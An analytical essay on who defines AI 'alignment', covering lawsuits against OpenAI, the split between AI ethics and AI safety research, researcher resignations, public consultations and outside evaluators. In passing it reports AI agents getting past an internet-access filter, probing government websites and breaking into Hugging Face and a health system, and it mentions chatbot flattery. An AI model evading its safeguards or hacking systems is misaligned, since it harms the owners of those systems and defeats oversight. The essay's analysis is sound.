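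The claims in the eight state suits were still allegations when Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) wrote about them in December, and no court appears to have ruled by then on whether ChatGPT's design is defective or OpenAI's marketing deceptive. Any influence the suits have had on OpenAI therefore came from the prospect of a ruling, the cost of defending them and the publicity. Such pressures can force a company to shift, as when it changes its rule the day before an expected order, but they create no rule that binds other developers.

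### Florida's motion and OpenAI's pause

On 28 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. According to WUSF's *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026), he wanted the company to stop developing models without independent safety mechanisms, stop letting minors use ChatGPT and stop giving the chatbot "human" attributes. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models that month, but the dates alone can make the lawsuit look more powerful than it was.

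However, the pause came first, and OpenAI had announced it by 25 September. The company traced it to an incident five days earlier, in which an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead connected the pause to OpenAI's agents probing American government websites over the summer, and neither account gives Florida a role.

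A simple explanation for why OpenAI's pause and Florida's motion for an injunction came so close together is that the misconduct of OpenAI's agents prompted both. It alarmed the company, and Uthmeier cited it as a reason for the injunction, including the Hugging Face attack and a break-in at an Australian government health system. The pause and the motion would have come at about the same time even if neither had influenced the other. Florida's case had been pending since June, though, and may have made OpenAI's lawyers quicker to recommend caution. A company being sued also has an obvious interest in presenting a pause as its own responsible choice.

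Uthmeier's motion also revives the dispute over GPT-4o. Many who protested in August 2025 valued the model because it seemed human. If a court granted the motion in full, seeming human would count as a failure in Florida, whatever users thought. Those users are not parties to the case, and the state is not obliged to represent their view of what is good for them.

### Suing in the industry's own words

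On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceXSI in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The nonprofits are the Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. They argue that the companies have broken California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News.

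The case relies heavily on warnings from the companies' own leaders. The plaintiffs cite Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Dario Amodei's 2025 estimate of a one-in-four chance that things go very badly. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* quotes their central claim: "Defendants know these systems do not consistently act in accordance with their intentions." Here "their" refers to the companies, so the claim describes a failure of alignment in the sense closest to engineering, where the standard is the developer's intention.

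That is an odd standard for four public-interest groups to adopt, because a model that did everything Meta or Google intended would meet it, even if it did things that the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online, would presumably oppose. Florida also borrowed from insiders when Uthmeier quoted Paul Christiano, a researcher on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, on the "continued difficulty of alignment". Kansas used OpenAI's term "rogue" for models that hacked other companies.

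Even the industry's opponents in court describe failure in its language, which could be read as confirming the critics' third premise, that others take the meaning of alignment from developers. But lawyers have a good reason to quote a defendant even when they disagree with it. A company's own statements are usually admissible against it, and the company can't easily dismiss them as an ignorant outsider's opinion. The nonprofits quote Amodei's odds to prove that he knew of the danger, but they don't accept his view that Anthropic should keep building.

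It is better to ask whether plaintiffs would still object if developers changed what alignment means. Suppose OpenAI redefined alignment as passing its own tests, and GPT-5's successors scored 99%. The Raines would still say that a chatbot that becomes a suicidal boy's closest confidant has failed, because their claim depends on what happened to their son. Arizona would still object to what Mayes called "a trained tendency toward agreement" in her press release (quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States*, 2026). The plaintiffs' idea of failure doesn't depend on OpenAI's definition, so these cases count against the second premise and give the third little support.

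According to the Reuters summary, the states want OpenAI to ensure that self-improving models are aligned with human values. An injunction must specify what the defendant may not do, so a judge who granted this demand would need to know whose values count and how to measure them. The court could appoint its own experts or look for a public standard, but the most detailed tests available would come from developers, like those OpenAI built with its clinicians. If the judge accepted OpenAI's tests as proof, the company would be setting the standard for its own compliance.

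## Whether others take the meaning from developers

Academics who criticise AI companies and researchers who resign from them can publish, testify and talk to reporters. Unlike the states and nonprofits suing the developers, they have no court that could force anyone to act on what they say. The critics' third premise is that researchers, journalists and officials take the meaning of alignment from developers. If that is true, these academics and former company researchers should either repeat the developers' meaning or fail to spread a different one.

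### What the ethics critics wanted

AI ethics grew out of research on systems already in use. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) cites studies of face-analysis software that made more errors for some groups than others, a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care, and language models with a hidden prejudice against African American dialect. Researchers in this field wanted developers to treat such harms as seriously as potential future disasters. They also wanted developers to say whose values a model serves, and to examine the institutions that build and use it as well as the model itself.

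*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the disagreement as one about alignment, which AI safety researchers treat as a problem of control and AI ethics researchers treat as a problem of justice. In the antidepressant example, a safety researcher might check whether the chatbot gives the woman the same answer when nobody is testing it. An ethics researcher might check whether it understands her equally well if she writes in African American English. They might also ask why she is consulting a chatbot instead of a doctor, a question that retraining the chatbot would not answer.

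Ethics researchers often complain that speculation about extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Safety researchers often reply that an engineer can't tell from a demand for "justice" what to change. The reply is partly fair, but an engineer who works only on what she can specify will miss harms that arise from how a hospital or a police force uses her model.

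### "Stochastic Parrots" and Timnit Gebru

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, wrote a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and others called *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. The "parrot" is a language model that strings together likely words without understanding them. Gebru, Bender and their colleagues argued that ever larger models use a lot of energy and absorb the prejudices of the web pages they learn from, and that people mistake their fluent text for understanding. They wanted developers to select and document training data instead of collecting as much as possible, and to consider whether they needed a larger model.

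Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the names of Google staff off it. She set conditions for doing either and said she would arrange to leave if Google didn't meet them. In December 2020 the company told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, writes that Google removed Gebru instead of addressing the harms she had identified. Dean's objection did address those harms, but a journal or conference can ask a writer to add missing citations, so their absence doesn't explain why Google wanted the paper withdrawn.

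Thousands of Google employees and academics signed a protest. In February 2021, Google promised new procedures for sensitive departures, and at about the same time it fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader and a co-author of the paper. Google could decide who studied ethics at the company, but the paper still came out in March 2021, and the American Dialect Society chose "stochastic parrot" as its AI-related word of the year for 2023.

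### What developers took up and what they dropped

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI cited the parrots paper a year later in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), which describes a method close to the one the company went on to use for ChatGPT. They listed biased and toxic text among the failures of language models, along with invented facts and ignored instructions. They attributed these failures to a "misaligned" objective, since the models were trained to predict the next word of a web page rather than to follow a user's instructions helpfully and safely. OpenAI thus counted one of the ethics critics' main complaints as an alignment failure.

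Ouyang and colleagues did not adopt Gebru and Bender's remedy. Gebru and Bender had blamed the training data and the race to build larger models, whereas Ouyang and colleagues started from a model trained on web data and added human feedback. When prompted to be respectful, their model produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than the one it was based on, but it did not improve significantly on two standard tests of bias.

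"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, also considers whose values the model had learned. It lists the roughly 40 contractors who rated the model's answers, the OpenAI researchers who instructed them, and the customers whose prompts OpenAI used, and explicitly makes no claim that these were the right people. This answers the critics' question candidly, but it leaves the same people deciding which values the model learns.

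Documentation followed a similar course. In 2019 Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues proposed "model cards", short documents that report how well a model works for different groups of people. Developers now publish a model card or "system card" with most major releases. OpenAI's March 2023 card for GPT-4 had a section on harms of representation, allocation and quality of service, which are terms from ethics research. One of the parrots paper's main recommendations was to document training data, but OpenAI refused to say how it had assembled GPT-4's, citing competition and safety.

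Discrimination now appears in the behaviour specifications, but rarely in the documents that determine whether a company may release a model. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should uphold fairness, and Anthropic's constitution lists equal treatment among the values Claude should weigh. The companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but Silva found that most have none for discrimination. Exceptions include the Canadian developer Cohere and the chipmaker NVIDIA, whose framework requires an ethics committee to review "unlawful discrimination at scale". At most companies, a model that gave Black patients worse advice would violate its instructions without triggering the procedure that could delay its release.

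Emotional reliance on chatbots, which *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) classifies as an ethics topic, got further, and OpenAI added it to its standard safety tests in October 2025. But by then the company was facing a wrongful-death suit and letters from attorneys general, so it is hard to credit the ethics papers with much of the change.

*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) says that AI safety broadened in response to ethics critiques to include research on governance and the wider systems in which models operate. That is plausible for the research field, but developers' frameworks are narrower. Developers mostly accepted criticism they could treat as a fault in the model's answers, and mostly declined to adopt the parts that would have limited what they built or required them to disclose how they built it.

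### Two literatures that rarely meet

Three recent studies measured the distance between safety and ethics research, each in a different way.

| Study | Papers | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and Miller | 6,442, from 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | Who writes papers together | 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | 3,555, up to July 2025 | Whether papers discuss the other field | 95.4% don't engage with it in any depth; 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to it |
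| Silva | 69,290, from 10 conferences, 2020–2025 | Which papers concern safety or ethics, and what harms they mention | 11% of safety papers and 78% of ethics papers mention harm to people or social groups |

The separation is real, but the headline figures somewhat exaggerate it. Roytburg and Miller counted co-authors, and researchers read many people they never write with. Their study also sorted papers by keywords, and by that method 51% of authors with at least two papers had published on both safety and ethics. Five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9% of the pairings between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% expected if the labels were random.

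Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, one of whom works at Google DeepMind, had a language model score how much each paper engaged with the other field. When they scored a sample themselves, their agreement with the model was modest, at 0.48 for engagement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where those reasons persuaded them, so the second figure is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than it appears.

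Silva found that none of 2,182 safety papers mentioned Black communities in its abstract. Her definition partly explains this, since she counted a paper as safety research if it concerned risks such as misalignment, misuse or catastrophe in highly capable systems, and usually counted social bias as ethics. She acknowledges this problem and also measured vocabulary separately from these categories. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described the harm in safety terms. Some of the others found that safety measures, including toxicity filters and alignment training, harmed speakers of African American English.

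Her choice of definition is evidence for the third premise. The *International AI Safety Report* offered a broader definition, but she took hers from the frameworks of the developers she criticises because it determines which risks they act on. Although she uses their definition in order to attack it, by measuring safety with it she still concedes that it is the one that counts.

Ethics researchers as a group have not made that concession. They have their own conferences, methods and meaning of alignment, and most of their papers ignore the safety field. Between 2020 and 2025, safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all papers, but ethics papers also rose, from 318 to 1,213, and their share stayed between 5% and 7%.

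The growth in safety research doesn't closely follow the developers' stated priorities either. Silva found only 28 papers on control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, the dangers companies emphasise in public. The true total is higher, because much of that work appears on company websites and never goes to a conference. Still, academics who publish on safety have mostly chosen to study how models work internally and how to attack them.

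Safety and ethics research often meet over values. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identified 59 papers that combine both fields' concerns. About 31% of these deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the papers that ignore the other field. Some of them use a safety technique, such as a reward model, to work on the ethics critics' question of whose values a system should have. A smaller group of papers, most of them by ethics researchers, reject the other field outright. One of their arguments is that people who worry about losing control of AI systems assume the systems have abilities they often lack. That argument has been harder to make since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

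### What senators repeated

The third premise also covers officials. Leach analysed six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, using Lukes's idea that the powerful can shape what other people want. She argues that senators adopted industry witnesses' beliefs that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must lead it.

Her best example is about AI's benefits. At the first hearing, Altman said that AI might one day help with climate change and cancer but that current systems couldn't. At the next, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without that qualification. Her example about inevitability is weaker. She quotes both an NVIDIA executive and Senator Cory Booker saying that the genie is out of the bottle. But Booker said it at the first hearing and the executive at the third, so Booker can't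 have taken it from him.

None of the three beliefs is about what alignment means. A senator could accept all of them and still think a chatbot is aligned only if it serves the user's welfare. Leach's study is good evidence that companies influenced how senators saw the technology, but it has little bearing on how they understood the word "alignment."

Her list of witnesses shows who got to speak. Mitchell appeared only at the last of the six hearings, titled "Insiders' Perspectives", as a former Google researcher. Her criticism of language models had been public for more than three years, but she was invited because she had worked at Google, which had fired her.

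### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left the company at the end of 2020, after he and several colleagues had disagreed with its leaders about its direction. He and those colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021.

No other departure has done as much to change what researchers mean by alignment. The widely borrowed "helpful, honest and harmless" definition came out of Anthropic that same year. But the founders had that influence because they raised enough money to train their own models. Their example supports the structural-power reading, since the industry's most successful dissenters got there by founding a developer. It also shows that developers disagree among themselves, and that staff who disagree can sometimes take their expertise elsewhere.

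### Leaving OpenAI in 2024

Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in May 2024. He had co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling systems smarter than people, and to which the company had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured. On leaving, he posted that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team. Eleven days after his post, it announced a safety committee made up of directors, including Altman. Altman later left the committee, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote it into their terms in 2025. Leike's resignation may have sped up the committee's creation, but OpenAI was also about to train a new model and had other reasons to want a committee. As far as anyone can show, his resignation affected news coverage more than it affected the rules.

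The same week, Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, had refused to sign. Altman said he was embarrassed and that the company had never taken back anyone's shares. Within days, OpenAI told most former employees it was releasing them from the promise.

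This was a forced change by almost any test. OpenAI kept the terms until reporters published them, and by dropping them it lost a way to keep its best-informed critics quiet. The change mattered because it allowed later critics to speak, but it doesn't belong directly to any of the four levels, since the terms applied to staff rather than models.

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did so in June 2024, in a letter known as "Right to Warn". Six of them signed anonymously, according to The Hill. They argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, yet confidentiality agreements stopped them from telling anyone except their employers. Engadget lists their four demands:

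- no retaliation against employees who raise concerns about safety
- an anonymous way to alert the public and regulators
- a culture of open criticism
- no agreements that bar employees from criticising the company over risks

California's SB 53 later met part of the letter's demand. It protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. State legislators were already considering such protections when the letter appeared, so the signatories strengthened an existing demand. They changed the agenda and perhaps helped change the law on who may report risks, but they did not ask for any say over what a model should do.

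### Two resignations in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a letter saying that the "world is in peril". Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* reports that he meant a series of connected crises, from bioterrorism to the industry's sycophancy. The letter reached about a million people. Sharma didn't ask for any particular rule, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have changed any because of him.

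Zoë Hitzig, an economist, resigned from OpenAI the same week, as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote in The New York Times that people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs because they thought it had no ulterior motive. She warned that advertising would give the company a reason to exploit what they had said, but her essay didn't stop the test.

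Hitzig, who had spent two years inside a frontier developer, was asking about users' welfare and the institution behind the model, much as the ethics critics do. This is unusual among the departures, since most of the others who left were concerned mainly with losing control of a powerful system. Even a chatbot that followed every instruction from OpenAI could manipulate people if the company earned more by it.

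### Serving staff ask for brakes

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, 1,134 employees of the leading developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the United States government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signatories soon passed 1,200, and Fortune (2026) names Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among them.

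A statement signed by a company's chief executive is hardly pressure on that company from below, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed this one. The statement asked for the means to slow down if that became necessary, but did not commit any signatory to doing so.

The letter helped make a slowdown respectable. In 2023 Blumenthal had told the Senate that a pause was not going to happen, but the staff behind the letter, who would have to carry out a pause, wanted to make one possible. Altman said on a podcast that the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development", but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) suggests that the Hugging Face attack had shaken him, so the letter may have had little to do with his remark. The staff had their employers' approval when they put a slowdown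 on the government's agenda, so this is weak evidence that outsiders can set that agenda.

### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He also said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

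Critics have long suspected that such warnings are advertising. Coxon was well placed to answer them because he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios in *Scoop* (2026). Colleagues who still worked there supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Within days, Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google had also resigned.

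More than 100 million people saw Coxon's post, against 6.1 million for Leike's. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that Leike had said nearly the same thing, as had others with more seniority. Lichtenberg suggests that the audience had changed. Americans had turned against data centres early in 2026, with 71% or more opposing one in their area in some polls, so many were ready to think badly of the industry. He also describes how repetition can make a claim seem more plausible, whether or not it is true. On either explanation, the size of Coxon's audience is little evidence of whether he is right, but it does suggest that a leaver's influence depends heavily on things no AI company controls.

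Politicians responded quickly. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the post with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the debate behind one bill. On 12 September, four days after the resignation, Amodei published a plan for slowing the industry and promised outside evaluators access to Anthropic's systems.

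Amodei had signed the staff letter in July, so he was probably heading that way already, and Coxon may only have affected the timing. Anthropic also circulated its own draft federal bill, which would override some state laws on AI safety. Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, said the draft turned ideas that Anthropic had promoted for months into legislative language. Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft was far from the strong federal standard the company had said should come with any such override. Coxon changed the agenda more than anyone who had left before him, but Anthropic, which he had accused of recklessness, was among the first to offer legislators a draft bill.

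### Whether leavers carry the developers' frame

A defender of the third premise could say that none of this counts against it. Coxon, Leike and Hubinger learned what alignment means inside the companies. They share many former colleagues' worry about controlling a superintelligence, and they say little about discrimination or who owns the models. Reporters listen to them because of where they worked. A senator persuaded by such people has still adopted the developers' technological frame, but indirectly.

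Some of the evidence fits this well. The week after he resigned, Coxon told NBC that Congress should for now "insist and allow that the current labs regulate themselves", according to Mint's *‘They want to slow down’*. He called the people who run the labs completely genuine, though he had just accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. His proposal would leave those companies writing the rules. Even hostile politicians borrow the insiders' vocabulary. Representative Ro Khanna accused AI executives of acting like a "priesthood" that speaks Latin to keep everyone else in the dark, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Yet he began by asking Amodei for his "P(doom)", insiders' slang for the probability of catastrophe.

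But the frame didn't originate with developers. Roytburg and Miller trace it to writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who were arguing about how to control superintelligent machines before Anthropic existed and didn't work for any company that trained such models. People who had read them later founded or joined the companies. So developers took the meaning of alignment as human control from outsiders, the reverse of what the third premise claims. Silva, following Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, objects to this lineage because she connects it to eugenics. Even if that history is right, it doesn't settle whether a system more capable than its overseers would be dangerous.

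The companies also can't easily change this meaning to suit themselves. By Hubinger's standard, his employer, Anthropic, has not solved alignment and is not clearly on track to do so. If Anthropic announced that alignment meant following its constitution, and that Claude met that definition, he would presumably still want a plan for superintelligence. A standard gives a developer little control when its own staff use it to judge that the developer falls short, though this one does help the company in one way, by making present harms look minor.

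Officials have been selective about which of the developers' claims they accept. Senator Bernie Moreno rejected the warning altogether, accusing Amodei of taking an alarmist approach before Anthropic's stock market flotation (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*). Julie Menin, speaker of the New York City Council, accepted the warning, but The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that she dismissed the idea of companies regulating themselves. She invited Coxon to testify on 5 October, and he told the council that nobody yet knows how to control any AI system. The bills before her council would let people harmed by AI sue developers in some circumstances, require outside validation of some systems before anyone could deploy them in the city, and pay whistleblowers a share of the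 fines.

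## Whether developers absorb the criticism

After users complained about flattery, OpenAI added tests for it. A defender of the structural-power reading can accept this and reply that OpenAI wrote the tests and decides what counts as passing. The same reply fits many of the other cases. It applies the critics' fourth premise, that developers absorb challenges to their meaning of alignment. If that premise holds, companies lost much less control in those cases than they appeared to.

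### How capitalism uses its critics

The best-known account of absorption concerns employers in France. In *The New Spirit of Capitalism* (1999), the sociologists Luc Boltanski and Eve Chiapello ask how capitalism has survived so much criticism. They argue that the pursuit of profit gives most people little reason to commit to a firm, so capitalism needs a moral justification, which they call its "spirit". Profit can't supply this justification, so firms borrow it from elsewhere, including their critics.

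Boltanski and Chiapello distinguish a "social" critique of poverty, inequality and selfishness from an "artistic" critique of work that stifles autonomy and creativity. Protesters made both in May 1968, when French students occupied universities and millions of workers went on strike. Employers first responded to the social critique with higher wages and more job security. This was expensive and didn't end the unrest, so during the 1970s they turned to the artistic critique and offered more independence and flexible hours. Boltanski and Chiapello compared management books from the 1960s and the 1990s and found that the later ones praised autonomy and creativity much as the protesters had. Workers gained some freedom but often lost security, because a firm organised around short projects can let people go when a project ends.

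In Boltanski and Chiapello's account, firms meet some of their critics' demands and use those changes to become more profitable or respectable, though criticism sometimes also makes firms submit to real constraints. Developers seem to have responded similarly to the ethics critics. They treated toxic text as a fault to train away but mostly ignored the demand to document training data. However, the French employers conceded only after mass strikes, and a research paper puts far less pressure on a company.

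### The decoy argument

Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, make a harsher argument. They use "the Project of AI" for the joint effort of technology companies and their financiers, and they think its most important product is a network of wealth and influence. Companies invest in one another, trade access to chips and data centres, and shape public policy in their own favour. They call a debate that draws attention away from this network a "decoy", and they argue that people who join one also strengthen the network, even when they mean to challenge it. Well-intentioned critics started some of these decoys.

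Vertesi and colleagues describe five decoys. One is the debate over what AI is. In 2023, academics and charities had to present their work as contributing to or criticising AI to win funding, and arguing about the definition did not redirect the money. Another is the belief that AI is inevitable, which makes investment look necessary and leaves people to discuss only how to shape what is coming. Vertesi and colleagues include public participation in this decoy because a community that helps design a system also helps build it, while the system's owners still decide where the capital goes. A third is the debate over "disruption", which focuses on how many jobs AI will replace while firms use AI to justify ordinary restructuring and a few companies gain power over whole industries.

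The remaining two decoys, safety and regulation, are the closest to alignment. Talk of human extinction can make AI companies look best placed to prevent it, and "safety" is vague enough to mean one thing to investors and another to the public. Altman asked the Senate in May 2023 to license AI developers, and Vertesi and colleagues compare him to the railway owners who helped write laws that protected them from newcomers. They also criticise the European Union's AI Act for letting many firms assess the risks of their own systems.

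They prefer measures aimed at the network, such as stronger antitrust enforcement, higher taxes on capital gains, and the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates how dominant "gatekeeper" companies deal with other firms. They concede that networks of power "can be contested or destabilized as they are under assembly", provided critics confront the network instead of individual companies or product specifications. The network also depends on the public and institutions continuing to take part.

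This theory is supported only by illustrations, some of them weak. Altman's request shows what he wanted, but Congress didn't create the licensing agency, so the episode can't show that regulation protected OpenAI. The decoy argument also differs from the fourth premise, because critics who pursue a decoy may win completely on the wrong issue, while critics whose challenge is absorbed win less than they seem to have won. Vertesi and colleagues call chatbot-assisted suicide a "reprehensible" harm, yet say that even attention to it gets drawn into the Project. A parent could reasonably answer that a chatbot that handles conversations about suicide well is worth having, regardless of who owns the data centres.

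### What would prove the premise wrong

The fourth premise risks fitting every possible event. Critics can treat a developer's rejection of a demand as evidence of its power and its acceptance as absorption of the criticism. Vertesi and colleagues run into this problem with open-source models and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They say these newcomers may disrupt the network, but also that established companies may profit from them. Both outcomes are plausible, but if the theory allows for both, neither can count against it.

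By definition, a developer that absorbs a demand keeps the power to decide what the demand requires. The premise therefore fails if outsiders can veto a model, if a body the developer doesn't control enforces the rule, or if the developer bears a lasting burden that it can't choose to end.

All three have happened in China, where officials set an examination that chatbots must pass before release. In the United States, the export-control order of June 2026 worked as a veto on two Anthropic models, but it did not concern what the models should say. The European Commission's power to order a model's withdrawal is too new to judge, and American courts have not yet ruled on ChatGPT's design.

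The premise is therefore false as a universal claim. A defender could say that it was meant to cover only users, academics and campaigners, not governments. That version is more plausible but less interesting, because it amounts to little more than the claim that companies keep control when nobody can force them to give it up.

Some developers have asked for an outside veto. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency able to block or withdraw dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. Vertesi and colleagues would probably call this a regulatory decoy, since a rich company can afford inspections that might ruin a small one. But an agency that could block Claude would have a real veto over Anthropic, whatever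 Amodei's motives for proposing it. The stronger objection is that a chatbot that made its users dependent could pass inspection, because Amodei's four risk areas are cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

### Asking the public

People who doubt the fourth premise will find consultations hard to dismiss, because developers invite the criticism and then decide what to do with it. In 2023, Anthropic and a nonprofit called the Collective Intelligence Project ran an experiment using an online tool where people write short statements and vote on one another's. Anthropic's researchers turned the popular statements into principles and trained a small model on them. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), the company reported that this model did about as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and showed less social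 bias.

Anthropic later took only one principle from the public's list, on respect for people with disabilities. The public's model had performed well, so poor results can't explain why the company adopted so little. It did so perhaps partly because its own constitution already contained much of the rest. Anthropic estimated that the two constitutions shared about half of their concepts and values, which is more overlap than Peter and Devlin's account suggests.

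OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company consulted about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and gave reasons. OpenAI didn't ask them to read its Model Spec. An OpenAI model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, so that researchers could see where the Spec and the public differed. The participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time.

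That figure may overstate public support for the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preference data could have helped the ranking model predict the participants' choices. The company also selected the prompts and generated the answers.

Disagreement was mostly about political material, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed rules, using their own judgement and an automated system, and internal reviewers decided which to accept. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI accepted a change on political content for broad audiences, refused to allow political content tailored to particular people, and deferred a decision on erotica.

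OpenAI had a sensible reason not to simply follow the rankings, since a participant judging one persuasive message can't see what would happen if a political campaign generated a million of them. But the company didn't check its final proposals with the participants. It also says that changes are less likely for rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the most important rules.

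OpenAI introduced the exercise by saying that "no single person or institution" should define ideal behaviour for everyone. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes such feedback as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. Yet OpenAI made every final decision. This fits the definition of absorption, and OpenAI could have avoided it fairly easily, for example by letting participants vote on the final wording or by promising to adopt any change that a large majority supported.

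### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The nonprofit METR publicly promoted similar policies the month it was published. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

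A reasonable argument for the change is that a pause by one careful company may only help less careful rivals, but Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too. By 2026 its models were far more capable, so the pledge was more likely to apply and would have been harder to keep. People who had wanted a binding commitment could complain but had no way to enforce the pledge. This is probably the clearest example of absorption among the American cases, because Anthropic adopted a demand that outsiders supported, kept the power to rewrite it, and later used that power.

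### Letting evaluators in

In September 2026 Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic, and Altman promised that evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI. That would be a large change from 2024, when AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* found that METR seemed to have had no special access to new models since early 2023. But access had already begun to improve before the promises. METR thanked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) for more access to private information and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations.

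Outsiders quickly said what the promises should require. More than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) on 18 September. They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, no pay that depends on their findings, and no other significant business with the company. The same day, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it had chosen Accenture, a consulting firm, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two firms already had a joint business group and that Anthropic would fund Accenture's work directly. The partnership falls short of at least the letter's condition on other business ties.

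The dispute then moved to what evaluators could publish. Amodei had said that they should publish their key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. Both companies had reason to worry about trade secrets, but information about how a company trains a model can be a trade secret and also evidence of danger.

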